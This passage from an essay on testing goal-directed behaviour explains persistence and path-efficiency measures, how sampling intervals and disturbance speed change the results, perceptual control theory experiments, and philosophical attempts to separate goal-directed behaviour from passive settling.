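For the second measure, the tester starts the system at several distances from the goal and records the length of each path it takes to get there. A system that always goes straight to the goal has paths exactly as long as its starting distances. On a graph of path length against starting distance, its results lie on a line with a slope of 1. Less direct systems have a steeper slope, S, and the measure is

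Q = 1/S

If each extra tile of starting distance adds four tiles of walking, S is 4 and Q is 0.25.

Suppose the beetle starts 2, 4 and 6 tiles from the sugar, in the same row, and makes several runs from each distance. The median path lengths are 4, 6 and 10 tiles. The best-fitting line that passes through zero has a slope of

S = (2×4 + 4×6 + 6×10) / (2² + 4² + 6²) = 92/56 = 1.64

so Q is 0.61. Lee and McShea use medians because a path can't be shorter than the starting distance but can be almost any amount longer. A single lost beetle could therefore distort an average. They compare the system with a perfect one, rather than a random one, because the path lengths of random walkers vary too much to give a stable slope.

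A system can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Lee and McShea describe a person who zigzags toward a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer. His P is high, but his path is very long, so his Q is low. Another person mostly makes small random moves but occasionally dashes straight for the goal, so her P is low and her Q is high.

This difference depends on steps of unequal value. If a system moves along a line in equal steps, with the same bias throughout, it gains an average of P steps per move. Its average path is then 1/P times its starting distance, and a Q calculated from averages would equal P. A large gap between the two scores on a line therefore needs an explanation.

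### A bacterium and a person

Lee and McShea tried both measures on recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel containing a chemical that attracts it, with the concentration rising steadily toward one end. They noted each cell's position along the channel every half second and discarded tracks shorter than two seconds. They then divided the channel into eleven bands and scored each separately.

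In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) were good, against a chance rate of 50%, so P was 0.045. Most bands scored about 0.04. If the moves were independent, chance would typically shift a score based on that many moves by only about 0.006. Moves from the same track are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, P was above zero in all nine middle bands on each of the three days of recording.

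Weak tendencies like this one take a lot of data to measure. Grognot and Taute estimated that about 3,000 tracks would be enough to measure *E. coli*'s average progress toward a chemical to within about 12%. For another species, which progressed at less than 0.5% of its swimming speed, about 24 times as many tracks still left an uncertainty of more than 40%.

To calculate Q, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and measured the paths of cells that reached it. One goal line gave a slope of 1.401 and a Q of 0.714. A second, closer to the high-concentration end, gave a slope of 1.994 and a Q of 0.502.

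These values are surprisingly high for cells with a P of 0.04. If the cells had moved in equal steps, their paths would have averaged about 25 times their starting distance. Unequal steps and the use of medians may explain part of the gap, but the choice of tracks probably explains more. The analysis included only cells that reached the goal line while the camera was following them, so many of the longest paths were missing. Lee and McShea recognized that short paths were more likely to be included, but saw no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope. That seems optimistic, since even random walkers would look efficient if a tester kept only the ones that arrived quickly. The bacterial data are therefore weak evidence that persistence and plasticity are independent. Testers who calculate Q should also report how many runs never reached the goal.

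The second demonstration used one person and a metal plate marked with a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 cm apart. A heat source sat under a different point in each run. The person started at the center and moved one finger along the grid lines, feeling for warmth, until he found the source. He made 917 moves over 40 runs.

Lee and McShea grouped the moves by distance from the source and corrected R for the edges of the plate. At distances of up to 12 grid units, P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. It was highest within about four units of the source, where the person could usually feel the heat. Farther away it was lower but mostly above zero, probably because he could see the edges and chose to move toward unexplored parts of the plate. Sensible searching can therefore raise P before a system has detected its goal. The groups at the greatest distances were too small to be reliable; one contained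 only two moves, both good, which gave a score of 1.

The slope of path length against starting distance was 5.673, so Q was 0.176. Part of this low score comes from the grid. Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but counted steps along the grid lines. A source three units across and four units up is five units away, but reaching it takes at least seven steps. A perfect searcher could therefore score well below 1, and Q does not correct for this.

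Lee and McShea decline to rank the person as more persistent or the bacteria as more plastic, because both the systems and their surroundings were different. The scores apply to cells in a channel and a finger on a hot plate, not to bacteria and humans in general. A person immersed in the bacteria's chemical would try to avoid drowning rather than swim toward the higher concentration. A fair comparison needs a task that suits both systems. They suggest comparing two related species of migrating bird, or a newer floor-sweeping robot with an older one.

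They set no threshold because they designed the measures for systems that most people already agree are goal-directed, and set aside the search for a definition after philosophers had failed to agree on one. They leave open whether someone will find a threshold later. It would have to exclude the marble in the bowl and allow for a tester's ability to raise or lower P just by changing how often the instrument takes a reading.

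### How the sampling interval changes persistence

Suppose a system drifts toward its goal at average speed v while also moving randomly, with diffusion coefficient D measuring the strength of the random motion. In the standard model, which *Dynamic Approach to Space and Habitat Use Based on Biased Random Bridges* applies to animals, progress over a sampling interval Δt is approximately normally distributed, with mean vΔt and standard deviation √(2DΔt).

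A move is good if the progress is greater than zero. The probability of this depends on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero:

vΔt / √(2DΔt) = v√(Δt/2D)

If Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of good moves is Φ(v√(Δt/2D)). Far from any edge, R is 0.5, so

P = 2Φ(v√(Δt/2D)) − 1

The drift grows in proportion to time, but the random spread grows only with the square root of time. Random motion therefore hides the drift over a short interval, but the drift eventually becomes larger than the spread.

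Suppose v is 2 μm/s and D is 200 μm²/s. P is then about 0.06 with a reading every half second, 0.18 with one every 5 seconds, 0.52 with one every 50 seconds, and 0.97 with one every 500 seconds. A tester could therefore call the same system almost aimless or almost perfectly persistent, depending only on the time between readings.

These illustrative values are realistic for swimming bacteria. Grognot and Taute measured a drift of 2.7 μm/s in *E. coli*, and *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion* gives a diffusion coefficient of about 100 μm²/s. The formula is only rough at half a second, because these cells swim in nearly straight lines for about a second at a time.

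Loosley, O’Brien and colleagues (2015), in *Describing Directional Cell Migration with a Characteristic Directionality Time*, offer a way to take a system's speed into account. Their directionality time is roughly how long an observer must watch before the drift stands out from the random motion. In one dimension it equals 2D/v², which is 100 seconds in the example. Substituting it into the formula for P gives

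P = 2Φ(√(Δt/t_d)) − 1

where t_d is the directionality time. In this model, P depends only on the ratio of the sampling interval to the directionality time.

This matters when a tester compares fast and slow systems. A fast system might have a directionality time of 0.1 seconds and a slow one 100 hours. If the tester reads the fast system once a second and the slow one once an hour, the fast system scores above 0.99 and the slow one about 0.08. The slow system seems to lack persistence, although the two differ only in speed. If the tester instead reads each system at intervals of a tenth of its directionality time, both score 0.25. For systems that return to a fixed value after a push, the tester can scale the interval to the response time, τ, instead.

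Loosley and colleagues estimate the directionality time from the squared distance that cells travel. The average squared distance grows in proportion to time in random motion and to the square of time in directed motion. The directionality time is the midpoint of the change from one pattern to the other. For human white blood cells crawling toward a chemical, they obtained 10.7 seconds on one surface and 21.2 seconds on another. Both figures are rough because errors in locating the cells distorted the data at intervals below about a minute. But the method uses many intervals at once, so the result depends much less on any one choice of Δt.

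Q also depends on the sampling interval. Straight lines between widely spaced readings cut off the bends in a path, so the path looks shorter and Q is higher. In *Simultaneous observation of intermittent locomotion of multiple fish*, the measured distance traveled by seven tagged fish fell as the interval rose from 5 to 300 seconds. If a tester records only where each run starts and ends, Q will be 1 for anything that reaches the goal. Very frequent readings have the opposite effect, since small errors in each position add false zigzags to the path.

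No general formula converts results from one sampling interval to another. Bailey and Claridge (2026), in *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks*, still call the effect of sampling on random walks an open problem. They solved part of it for walks in which each step tends to continue in the direction of the last. Such walks look more random as the readings become sparser.

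To check for a steady drift toward the goal, the tester calculates P from a detailed record, then recalculates it using every second reading, every fourth, every eighth and so on. P should rise if there is a steady drift, and fall toward zero if the system merely happened to be facing the goal and kept going for a while. Each recalculation uses fewer moves, so the tester should report N with every score.

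### Different routes to the same end

Q covers different starting points but not different routes. Von Bertalanffy's equifinality included both. According to UIA's encyclopedia entry *Equifinality*, an open system can also reach its final state "in different ways". He contrasted this with closed systems, in which the starting conditions determine the outcome, as the planets' positions today determine their positions next year. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, he thought equifinality could distinguish organisms from physical devices, but computer models of goal-seeking behavior have since blurred the distinction.

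In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in as straight a line as they can, so an observer who saw only their paths could not tell the two cases apart until something blocked the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever instead of going around it, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way. For the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

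James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles blown into a pail of water rise to the surface, and so does a frog that needs to breathe. Under an upside-down jar of water, the bubbles stay trapped at the top. The frog explores until it swims down and out under the rim, even though this first takes it farther from the air.

Physiologists of the time ran experiments that blocked an animal's usual way of reaching a result. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. After they amputated that foot, the frog often used its left foot instead. Two of James's sources, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that a mere trigger mechanism would not switch feet, just as the right trigger of a shotgun doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. When Goltz sewed up one leg of a brainless frog and laid the frog on its back,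 it still turned over, using the different movements this required.

Pflüger and Lewes took such results as evidence of intelligence in the spinal cord, but that conclusion goes well beyond the results. A frog might have two built-in reflexes, with the second starting if the irritation continues. The sewn-up leg is harder to explain this way, because frogs are unlikely to have a reflex for that situation. In general, the more unfamiliar obstacles a system overcomes, the less likely it is to be working through a fixed list of responses.

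### How to block a route

The tester first records several undisturbed runs to learn the system's usual route, then blocks that route while leaving at least one other open. The obstacle should not cut off the signal from the goal, because then a failure may mean only that the system could no longer detect the goal. James's card meets this requirement because magnetism passes through it, so the magnet still pulls the filings and they fail only because they don't change their path.

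The trading program might usually return to its target by selling shares on one exchange. In a simulation, the tester can force a purchase and then make that exchange reject every order. If the program keeps sending the same rejected order, it resembles the filings, but if it sells on a second exchange, it has found another route. For the bean shoot, the tester could put a clear panel between the tip and the pole, leaving a gap at one side.

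The system also needs enough time, because a detour takes longer than the usual route and finding it may take longer still. If a shoot normally reaches the pole in a day, a film of its first hour at the panel would show only a shoot pressed against an obstacle. Before the test begins, the tester should set a deadline of several times the usual travel time.

Reaching the goal is not enough to show goal-directedness, because a random walker would eventually get around a wall too. The tester therefore also needs matching runs with the obstacle in place but no goal behind it. Suppose 15 of 20 systems reach the right spot by the deadline when the goal is there, and 4 of 20 do when it isn't. If the goal made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments.

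P can be badly misleading in this kind of test. Suppose Romeo stands at the wall with Juliet one pace away on the other side, and the nearest gate is 12 paces to his left. He walks 12 paces to the gate, one pace through it and 12 paces back. Only the last 13 of his 25 moves reduce his straight-line distance from Juliet, so with R at 0.5, his P is 0.04. That is about the same as the bacteria's score, although he took the shortest route. Measuring distance along the shortest open route fixes this, because all 25 moves then count as good and P is 1. But the tester has to know every open route, and P will still be lower if Romeo doesn't know where the gate is and tries the other direction first.

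A success is stronger evidence than a failure. If someone unplugs the only heater a thermostat controls, the thermostat cannot warm the room another way, but it may still have been regulating the temperature before. The frog that lost its foot sometimes moved only the stump through the air. Before interpreting a failure, the tester should confirm that the system was physically able to use the other route, for example by starting it partway along that route.

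### Where the measures stop working

For both measures, the tester must know where the goal is to count moves toward it. In practice, the tester uses the location of the candidate goal, so the scores apply only to that candidate. A beetle heading for a damp patch just beyond the sugar will score well for the sugar too. For R, the tester must also know where the edges are and what else affects the system's movement. Lee and McShea also exclude escape, such as a rabbit running from a fox, and goals that exist only in a person's thoughts.

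The count of good moves ignores their size. A program that starts above its target, makes nine sales of one share and then buys 1,000 shares has made nine good moves out of ten, yet it ends up much farther from the target. Lee and McShea suggest that future versions of the measure could give larger weights to better moves. Until then, a tester can plot the distance from the goal over time alongside P, which would reveal the large purchase.

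As with repeated recoveries, the system and its surroundings have to stay stable while the tester collects data. A single P would be misleading if the person at the metal plate got better at searching over his 40 runs, or if the heat source moved during a run. The tester can combine data from several individuals only if they respond similarly. The measures treat each path as independent, so they cannot account for bacteria that influence one another.

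Stability is hardest to ensure in slow systems. A tester can shorten the sampling interval to collect enough moves before a plant changes, but this also lowers P. If the tester instead records several similar plants at once, it is safer to score each plant separately before combining the scores.

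## Disturbing the system at a speed it can answer

Persistence and equifinality describe how a system reaches a goal, but many systems are already at their goal. To test such a system, the tester has to push it away from the goal and see whether it compensates. The result depends heavily on how quickly the tester applies and removes the push.

### The test for the controlled variable

The best-developed procedure comes from perceptual control theory, which holds that people and animals act to keep what they sense at preferred values. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) tries the procedure on people at a computer screen, and *You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) explains it with the example of a beaver building a dam.

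The tester guesses what the beaver controls, such as the noise of running water, and predicts how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing resisted. Suppose a loudspeaker playing the sound of a stream should raise the noise near the beaver by 20 decibels. If the noise rises by that much and stays there, the beaver isn't controlling it, and the tester needs a new guess. If the beaver piles mud on the loudspeaker until the noise drops, the guess may be right. The tester then tries other disturbances that should change the noise, and accepts the guess only if they all have little lasting effect. Marken notes that nobody had run the full test on beavers, although observations of dam building fit the idea.

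The easiest step to neglect is predicting how much the disturbance would change the system if nothing counteracted it. A small change is evidence of control only if the disturbance should have caused a large one. The tester can sometimes calculate the expected change or measure it in a similar system that cannot act. A copy of the trading program that cannot send orders shows what a forced purchase does to the holding. For an animal in a cold room, a jar of warm water of about the same size gives a rough idea of how fast the body would cool without shivering.

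Watching only the response is also a mistake. If someone puts a heater next to a thermostat, the furnace cuts its output, but Marken points out that a device controlling humidity could respond in the same way. To show that the thermostat controls temperature, the tester has to check that the temperature stays near its earlier value.

### A measure of stability

Powers expressed the comparison between prediction and result as a number. In one of his experiments, a practiced subject held a control stick and watched four short bars, or cursors, on a screen. Each cursor drifted up and down under its own random disturbance. The stick moved all four by equal amounts, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject chose one cursor and held it still while the other three drifted.

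An observer can work out which cursor the subject chose by calculating a stability factor for each:

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

V_obs is the observed variance of the cursor's position. V_exp is the variance expected if the stick's movements were unrelated to the disturbance, which is the sum of their two variances. S is zero if the subject isn't controlling the cursor, negative if the subject's actions steady it, and positive if they make it less steady. For the chosen cursor, S was typically between −4 and −9, so the cursor strayed only a fifth to a tenth as far as expected. The other cursors scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs.

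The same calculation works for the trading program. Suppose forced trades alone would make its holding vary with a standard deviation of 100 shares, and so would the program's own trades alone. If the two sets of trades were unrelated, the holding would have a standard deviation of √(100² + 100²), or about 141 shares. If the observed standard deviation is only 20, S is 1 − 141/20, or about −6.

Powers then covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, and the subject lost control of it. Covering the other cursors made no difference. This check is worth copying wherever the tester can block a signal, because a system has to sense a variable to control it, whereas a spring resists a push without sensing anything.

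A tester who measures the wrong variable can miss good control. Powers also asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant, and some kept two cursors level with each other while both wandered. If the cursors' disturbances are independent and equally large, each cursor on its own scores about −0.7, well within the range for uncontrolled cursors. The control is visible only in the difference between their positions. Powers counted 16 aspects of this simple display that a subject could hold constant, one at a time, with a single stick.

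### When the system cannot cancel the disturbance

Sometimes the only disturbance that would distinguish between two candidate variables is one the system cannot cancel. A tracking experiment with two participants got around this by using computer models. Each participant moved a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down some distance to the side. The participant might be controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target, which is the more obvious candidate, or the angle of the line joining them, since both are zero when the cursor is level with the target.

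The horizontal gap between cursor and target affects the angle between them but not the vertical distance. A cursor that is 1 cm too low is off by 11° if the gap is 5 cm, but by only 3° if the gap is 20 cm. The participants couldn't change the gap to compensate, but the two hypotheses still predict different results. Someone who controls the distance should track equally well at any gap, while someone who controls the angle should track worse as the gap widens, because the same vertical error makes a smaller angle and so produces a weaker correction.

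The participants completed one-minute trials at five gaps of up to 20 cm, with an easy and a difficult target motion at each. For both motions, their tracking got worse as the gap widened. A simulated tracker that controlled the angle matched this decline almost perfectly, with an R² of .99, against .51 for one that controlled distance. Even .51 overstates the distance model's fit, because R² here is a squared correlation, which ignores direction, and for one participant the model's tracking got slightly better as the gap widened.

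The angle model also needed revision because it tracked much better than the humans at every gap. Adding random noise equal to 3% of its output range fixed this. The distance model improved when it ignored errors below a threshold that rose with the gap, but this took four adjustable numbers instead of one. The two revised models matched the participants' overall scores equally well, but the angle model followed their cursor movements more closely. Two participants are too few to say what people in general control when they track a target, but the experiment shows that a tester can compare candidate variables by how performance changes, even if the system cannot resist the change that separates them.

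### Why good control is hard to see

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) filmed a demonstration with two pens, a whiteboard and a rubber band knotted in the middle. Two people each held a pen inside one end of the band. The first moved his pen freely. The second had secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot on the board, so he had to move his pen about equally far in the opposite direction. The knot barely moved, while the pens left elaborate drawings.

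None of 102 viewers worked out what the second person was doing. Many thought he was copying the other person or drawing something, such as boxing kangaroos. In an online version, 13% of the 203 people who were new to the demonstration got it right. Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped, since 5 of 40 succeeded, compared with 4 of 39 who watched the pen.

Willett and colleagues also built a computer model that controlled only the position of the knot. The model's pen movements correlated .98 with the real ones, although it received no direct information about the other pen. The mirrored drawing can therefore be a side effect of steadying the knot, but someone trying to mirror the other pen would also steady the knot by accident. We know which goal the man in the film had because he was secretly given instructions, but a bean shoot has no instructions to check. A tester could tell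 the two goals apart by using a band that stretched more easily on one side, because steadying the knot would then take unequal movements.

The model fitted best when its target was slightly to one side of the dot. The man was looking at the board from an angle, so the knot looked centered to him when it was not. A tester should therefore measure the value a system returns to and not assume it exactly equals the candidate goal.

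The better the control, the less the controlled variable moves and the more closely the actions mirror the disturbance. In Powers's experiments, the correlation between the stick and the controlled cursor was usually below .1, while the correlation between the stick and the disturbance was above .99 in magnitude. The subjects could detect the disturbance only through the cursor, but a researcher looking for what they were responding to would probably discard the cursor because of its low correlation with the stick.

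Marken calls this a paradox, because the only possible cause of the hand movements seems not to cause them. It is less puzzling if the cursor's error determines how fast the hand moves rather than where it is. In the simplest model of this kind, the error and the hand's position have zero correlation over a full cycle, even when control is poor. A near-zero correlation is therefore evidence of control only if the variable also moves much less than predicted.

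The size of the response can also mislead. Powers changed the relation between stick and cursor so that the same stick movement had more effect in some positions than in others. Most subjects noticed nothing and kept the cursor just as steady, but their pattern of stick movements changed to suit the new relation. Marken's example is a cyclist who seems to become more responsive on a wet road, when only the road has changed. A strong response may therefore reflect what the surroundings require rather than a stronger tendency toward the goal.

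### How speed changes the result

Suppose a disturbance, d, and the system's own action, u, both shift a variable x, measured from its goal value:

x = d + u

The system changes its action at a rate proportional to the remaining error:

du/dt = −x/τ

After one sudden push, this gives the exponential recovery described earlier. To see what happens when the disturbance keeps changing, differentiate the first equation and substitute the second:

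dx/dt + x/τ = dd/dt

If the disturbance rises and falls as d = A sin(ωt), where ω is 2π divided by the length of a cycle, x settles into a cycle of the same length. The fraction of the disturbance left uncorrected is

ωτ / √(1 + ω²τ²)

The table gives this fraction for a system with a response time of one day. It also gives the size of the system's own action, as a percentage of the disturbance, and the stability factor that a tester would calculate.

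| Length of one cycle | Disturbance left uncorrected | Size of the system's action | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 6% | 100% | −21.5 |
| 30 days | 20% | 98% | −5.8 |
| 10 days | 53% | 85% | −1.5 |
| 3 days | 90% | 43% | −0.2 |
| 1 day | 99% | 16% | −0.03 |

The system passes the test when the disturbance has a 30-day cycle, scoring as well as the practiced subjects at the screen. With a one-day cycle, the same unchanged system fails because its score is no different from that of an uncontrolled cursor.

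The system still responds to the one-day cycle, as the third column shows, but its action is small and lags by nearly a quarter of a cycle, so it cancels almost none of the disturbance. A tester who records only the variable will therefore see no sign of control. If the tester also records the system's actions, the weak, late response will be visible, and the tester can try a slower disturbance.

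In this model, the system halves a disturbance whose cycle lasts about 11 response times and cuts one whose cycle lasts about 63 to a tenth of its size. For a bean shoot with a response time of two hours, these cycles last 22 hours and a little over five days. For a trading program with a response time of 20 milliseconds, they last about 0.2 and 1.3 seconds.

Very slow disturbances cause a different problem. With the 100-day cycle, so little of the disturbance remains that a crude instrument may not detect it, and the tester has to rely on the record of the system's actions.

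Powers deliberately chose slow disturbances. His random signal contained little that changed faster than once every five seconds, and he limited his analysis to speeds at which people can keep up. His stability factors therefore describe people at those speeds, and faster disturbances would have produced weaker ones.

### One system, several speeds

A system may also control some variables faster than others. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, showed 16 students a shape that jumped around a circle and changed size as it went. At random times the shape changed from a circle to a square, reversed direction, or began to change size in a different order. On each trial, the student tried to keep one of these three features constant by pressing a button that undid the change.

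The display ran at 50, 100, 200 or 450 milliseconds per frame. The researchers measured how much of the time the chosen feature was in its goal state. They left out two students who scored below the 50% expected by chance on several trials. The other 14 controlled shape best, even at the fastest speed. Their control of direction improved as the frames slowed to 200 milliseconds. Their control of size order improved clearly only when the frames slowed from 200 to 450 milliseconds.

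Because the students used the same button for every feature, differences in movement can't explain the result. Marken and colleagues conclude that complex features take longer to perceive, and add that muscles or other physical parts may limit the speed of control in other tasks. A tester who used only the fast displays might have decided that the students had no goal for the order of sizes, even though they had been told to control it and could do so at a slower speed.

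Organizations often have a similar arrangement. A disturbance lasting a second tests only a trading program, while one lasting a month tests the program and its risk manager together. Marken notes that such a hierarchy is stable only if its lower levels are faster than its higher ones.

### Delay and overshoot

The simple model assumes that the system responds to its current error, but real systems often respond to an old one. Suppose the trading program gets late reports of its holding. After a forced purchase, it starts selling only when the first report of the extra shares arrives. When the extra shares are gone, the latest report still shows some, so the program keeps selling and ends up below its target. It then buys too many shares for the same reason.

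In this model, a delay of less than about 0.37τ causes no overshoot. A delay between 0.37τ and 1.57τ makes the system overshoot and then settle. With a longer delay, each swing is larger than the last, as in the light-seeking machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues described. If τ is 20 milliseconds, the program begins to overshoot at a delay of about 7 milliseconds, and its swings begin to grow at about 31 milliseconds.

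Powers found the same pattern in a system that corrects errors in steps. Suppose it calculates a correction of 30 units for each unit of error. It would overshoot wildly if it made the whole correction at once, but it reaches the right value in a single step if it moves only 1/31 of the way toward the calculated output. Moving farther makes it overshoot, and at 2/31 it oscillates forever. A system that corrects its errors strongly therefore has to limit how fast its output changes.

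A delay can also make a system amplify a disturbance. If the system with a response time of one day also has a delay of one day, it still cuts a 30-day cycle to about 21% and leaves 99% of a one-day cycle. But it makes a five-day cycle 2.9 times as large as it would be if the system did nothing, because the corrections arrive after the disturbance has begun to reverse. The stability factor at that speed is slightly positive. Tests at 30 days and one day would not reveal this amplification, and a test at five days alone would suggest that the system was working against its own goal.

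### Actions too fast to correct

Some actions end before any correction could begin. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the example of a snake striking at a frog, and modern footage supports their reasoning. In *Kinematics of strikes in venomous snakes* (2025), Cleuren, Rule and colleagues filmed, at 1,000 frames per second, 36 species striking at a warm cylinder of gel. Of the vipers, 84% reached it in under 90 milliseconds. *Rattlesnakes are extremely fast and variable when striking at kangaroo rats* describes two strikes in the wild that failed because the prey jumped clear within 30 milliseconds of starting to move, as one would expect if the snake could not correct its strike.

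*Born Knowing* (Catania, 2010) provides more direct evidence from tentacled snakes, which catch fish in strikes lasting 30 to 40 milliseconds. Just before striking, the snake twitches its body, which usually startles the fish into fleeing in a predictable direction. The snake aims where the fish's head is about to be. When a sheet of glass separated the snakes from the fish, the fish never fled, but the snakes still struck an average of 6 mm to the side. They did not correct their aim when the expected movement didn't happen.

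A tester would find no compensation during the strike, but a snake can correct its bite afterward. In half of the viper species that Cleuren and colleagues filmed, the snake pulled out one or both fangs after a poor bite and put them back at a better angle. A tester can therefore look for feedback across a whole hunt, or across many strikes, as long as the candidate goal specifies which.

Researchers already do this with saccades, the quick eye movements people make when looking from one thing to another. According to *Oculomotor behavior can be adjusted on the basis of artificial feedback signals*, saccades are too quick for vision to guide them once they start. If the eye lands in the wrong place, a small second movement can correct the error, and repeated errors change later saccades. Experimenters produce these errors by moving the target during the saccade, which the person doesn't notice.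 In *Adaptive control of movement deceleration during saccades*, Orozco, Albert and Shadmehr (2021) found that one error changed only how the next saccade slowed down, while repeated errors also changed how saccades sped up.

This kind of test counts attempts instead of clock time. *A generative learning model for saccade adaptation* varied the target's shift in a smooth cycle from trial to trial, just as a tester might vary a disturbance from day to day. Suppose a system corrects a tenth of its latest error on each attempt. If the shift cycles every 300 attempts, the system cuts the resulting error to about a fifth of the shift's size, but if it cycles every ten, the corrections do nothing useful. In *Learning from the past*, the target jumped inward, jumped outward or stayed put at random while monkeys moved their eyes, so the monkeys had no pattern to learn.

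The system also has to find out how each attempt ended. Catania used barriers to keep the snakes from touching the fish, to prevent learning. The snakes were newborns that had eaten only dead fish, so they had not learned their aim from earlier hunts. He concludes that natural selection shaped their aim over many generations. His results are evidence about the function of the aim, but they do not show that an individual snake corrects its errors. To test for that, someone would have to let the snakes catch fish, shift the fish by the same amount during every strike, and measure whether later strikes landed closer.

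### A sweep of speeds, sizes and kinds

Since a single disturbance can give the wrong answer, the tester needs a planned series of them.

1. Estimate τ from a pilot test, then write down how far each disturbance should move the variable if nothing resists it.
2. Apply disturbances with cycles of about 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 response times, in random order. Record the variable, the disturbance and the system's actions throughout, and wait for the first few cycles to pass before measuring. Biologists have used this approach on yeast, with salt levels that rise and fall.
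3. Plot the fraction left uncorrected against the length of the cycle. A smooth fall from nearly 100% toward zero as the cycles get longer fits the simple model. A peak above 100% suggests a delay, and the tester should add more speeds around it.
4. Repeat a few speeds with disturbances of different sizes. In the simple model, the fraction left uncorrected is the same at every size. If the system ignores small disturbances, it may be unable to detect them. If it fails only on large ones, it may have reached its limit, like a heater that can offset a drop of 15°C but not one of 25°C.
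5. Change the kind of disturbance. Push in both directions, and use sudden, steady and irregular pushes as well as regular cycles. If the tester forces the trading program to buy 1,000 shares every second, the simple model predicts a constant excess of 20 shares, which is the rate multiplied by τ. It also helps to move the variable by different means, or to make the system's own actions less effective, because a system that controls the variable should adjust to both.
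6. Skip an occasional push in a regular series. If the system acts anyway, it is following a rhythm or predicting the push, and its success against the regular series may not carry over to irregular disturbances.
7. Block the system's information about the variable, if possible, and repeat a disturbance that it resisted well. If it resists just as well, it is probably sensing something else or not sensing anything.

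The longest cycle in the series lasts two seconds for a system with a response time of 20 milliseconds, but more than 16 years for one with a response time of 60 days. The tester can save time by combining several speeds in one irregular disturbance and separating their effects afterward, provided that the system responds to large and small disturbances in the same way. Changes that happen anyway, such as the seasons, can supply some of the slowest disturbances. If the longest cycles would still take too long, the tester should report the range of speeds tested and leave open whether the system controls the variable at slower speeds.

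## Telling goal-directed behavior from passive settling

A ball in a bowl seems to meet all three criteria. It rolls back when someone flicks it up the side, which shows persistence, and it reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, which shows equifinality. It also seems to compensate, because a finger has to press harder to push it farther up the curve. In a felt-lined bowl, where the ball rolls straight to the bottom without overshooting, P and Q would both be close to 1.

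Gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl explain all of this. Passive settling is therefore harder to rule out than random wandering, which would produce different paths. Philosophers have proposed several changes to the criteria, but most of the revised versions still classify some ordinary things without goals as goal-directed or exclude some that have goals.

### The dispute of 1950

The 1943 paper's definition of a goal relies on a "definite correlation" between the behaving object and something else. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that the paper never defines "correlation". In ordinary speech, two things are correlated if they have some mutual relationship. A ball at the bottom of a bowl has a definite relationship to the bowl, so on this reading it has reached a goal. Taylor also noted that the paper's definition of behavior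 covers a still object with other things moving around it.

*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether a person steers the car or sensors and controls do. For a tester, a better comparison is an empty car rolling downhill behind the man. If he turns into a driveway, a steered car turns after him, while the empty one rolls past. But moving the target doesn't show that a ball settling in a bowl is passive. Its target is the bottom of the bowl, so when someone carries the bowl across the room, the ball moves with it.

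The 1943 paper gave a partial answer by requiring purposeful behavior to be active. The ball is passive because the hand that lifts it supplies the energy for its return. But the rule wrongly counts a cup of hot coffee as active, because the coffee warms the air with its own stored heat as it settles to room temperature, however hot it starts. Iced coffee settles at the same temperature but counts as passive. The rule also excludes the soaring bird and the float valve in a toilet tank, which stops the water at a set level using only energy from the water.

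### Independent parts, programs and convergence

To exclude cases like the ball in the bowl, Nagel required separate parts that adjust to one another. The ball's position determines, by physical law, the force that returns it. In a mammal, no such law ties the rate at which the kidneys remove water to the rate at which the muscles release it. Either rate could change without the other, so their adjustment to each other needs an explanation.

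But a working thermostat responds to temperature as reliably as the ball responds to gravity, so its parts look independent only if we imagine connecting them differently. A tester can actually change the connection by cutting the wire between the thermostat and the furnace, but the bowl has no such wire. A lake behind a dam also seems to meet Nagel's requirement. At any moment, rain can fall at any rate, regardless of the flow over the spillway. After a storm, the lake spills faster, driven only by gravity, until its level falls back to the lip.

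Douglas Ehring raised a different objection to Nagel in 1984. He imagined a bird of prey that systematically misses its mark and usually wounds its victims without killing them. Tugby explains that the bird's actual and hypothetical behavior both suggest that its goal is to wound, although the example assumes that its goal is to kill. A definition can therefore exclude the ball and still identify the wrong goal. A tester could leave a wounded animal within the bird's reach and see whether the bird strikes again, since a bird that wanted only to wound should stop.

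Lowell Nissen described the opposite problem, in which a person has a goal but doesn't persist. Someone may want to unlock a door but give up if the lock looks intimidating, or want to lift a heavy weight but pull a muscle on the first attempt. Nagel's account seems to exclude both cases. They give testers a reason to try milder disturbances before concluding that a system has no goal.

The biologist Ernst Mayr tried to distinguish goal-directed behavior from passive settling by looking for an internal program, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it to an end. His most important example was DNA. He called a process "teleomatic" if simple natural laws alone bring it to its end, and, as Babcock and McShea note in *Agency as Internal Control*, he included a rock falling down a well. But Mayr also counted the weight inside a loaded die as a simple program,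 even though the die comes to rest by passive settling. Such cases are hard to exclude from the definition. The spinning weights of a steam engine's governor close a valve as the engine speeds up, but the governor contains nothing like a code. If its shape counts as prearranged information, the shape of a bowl that a marble settles in should count too.

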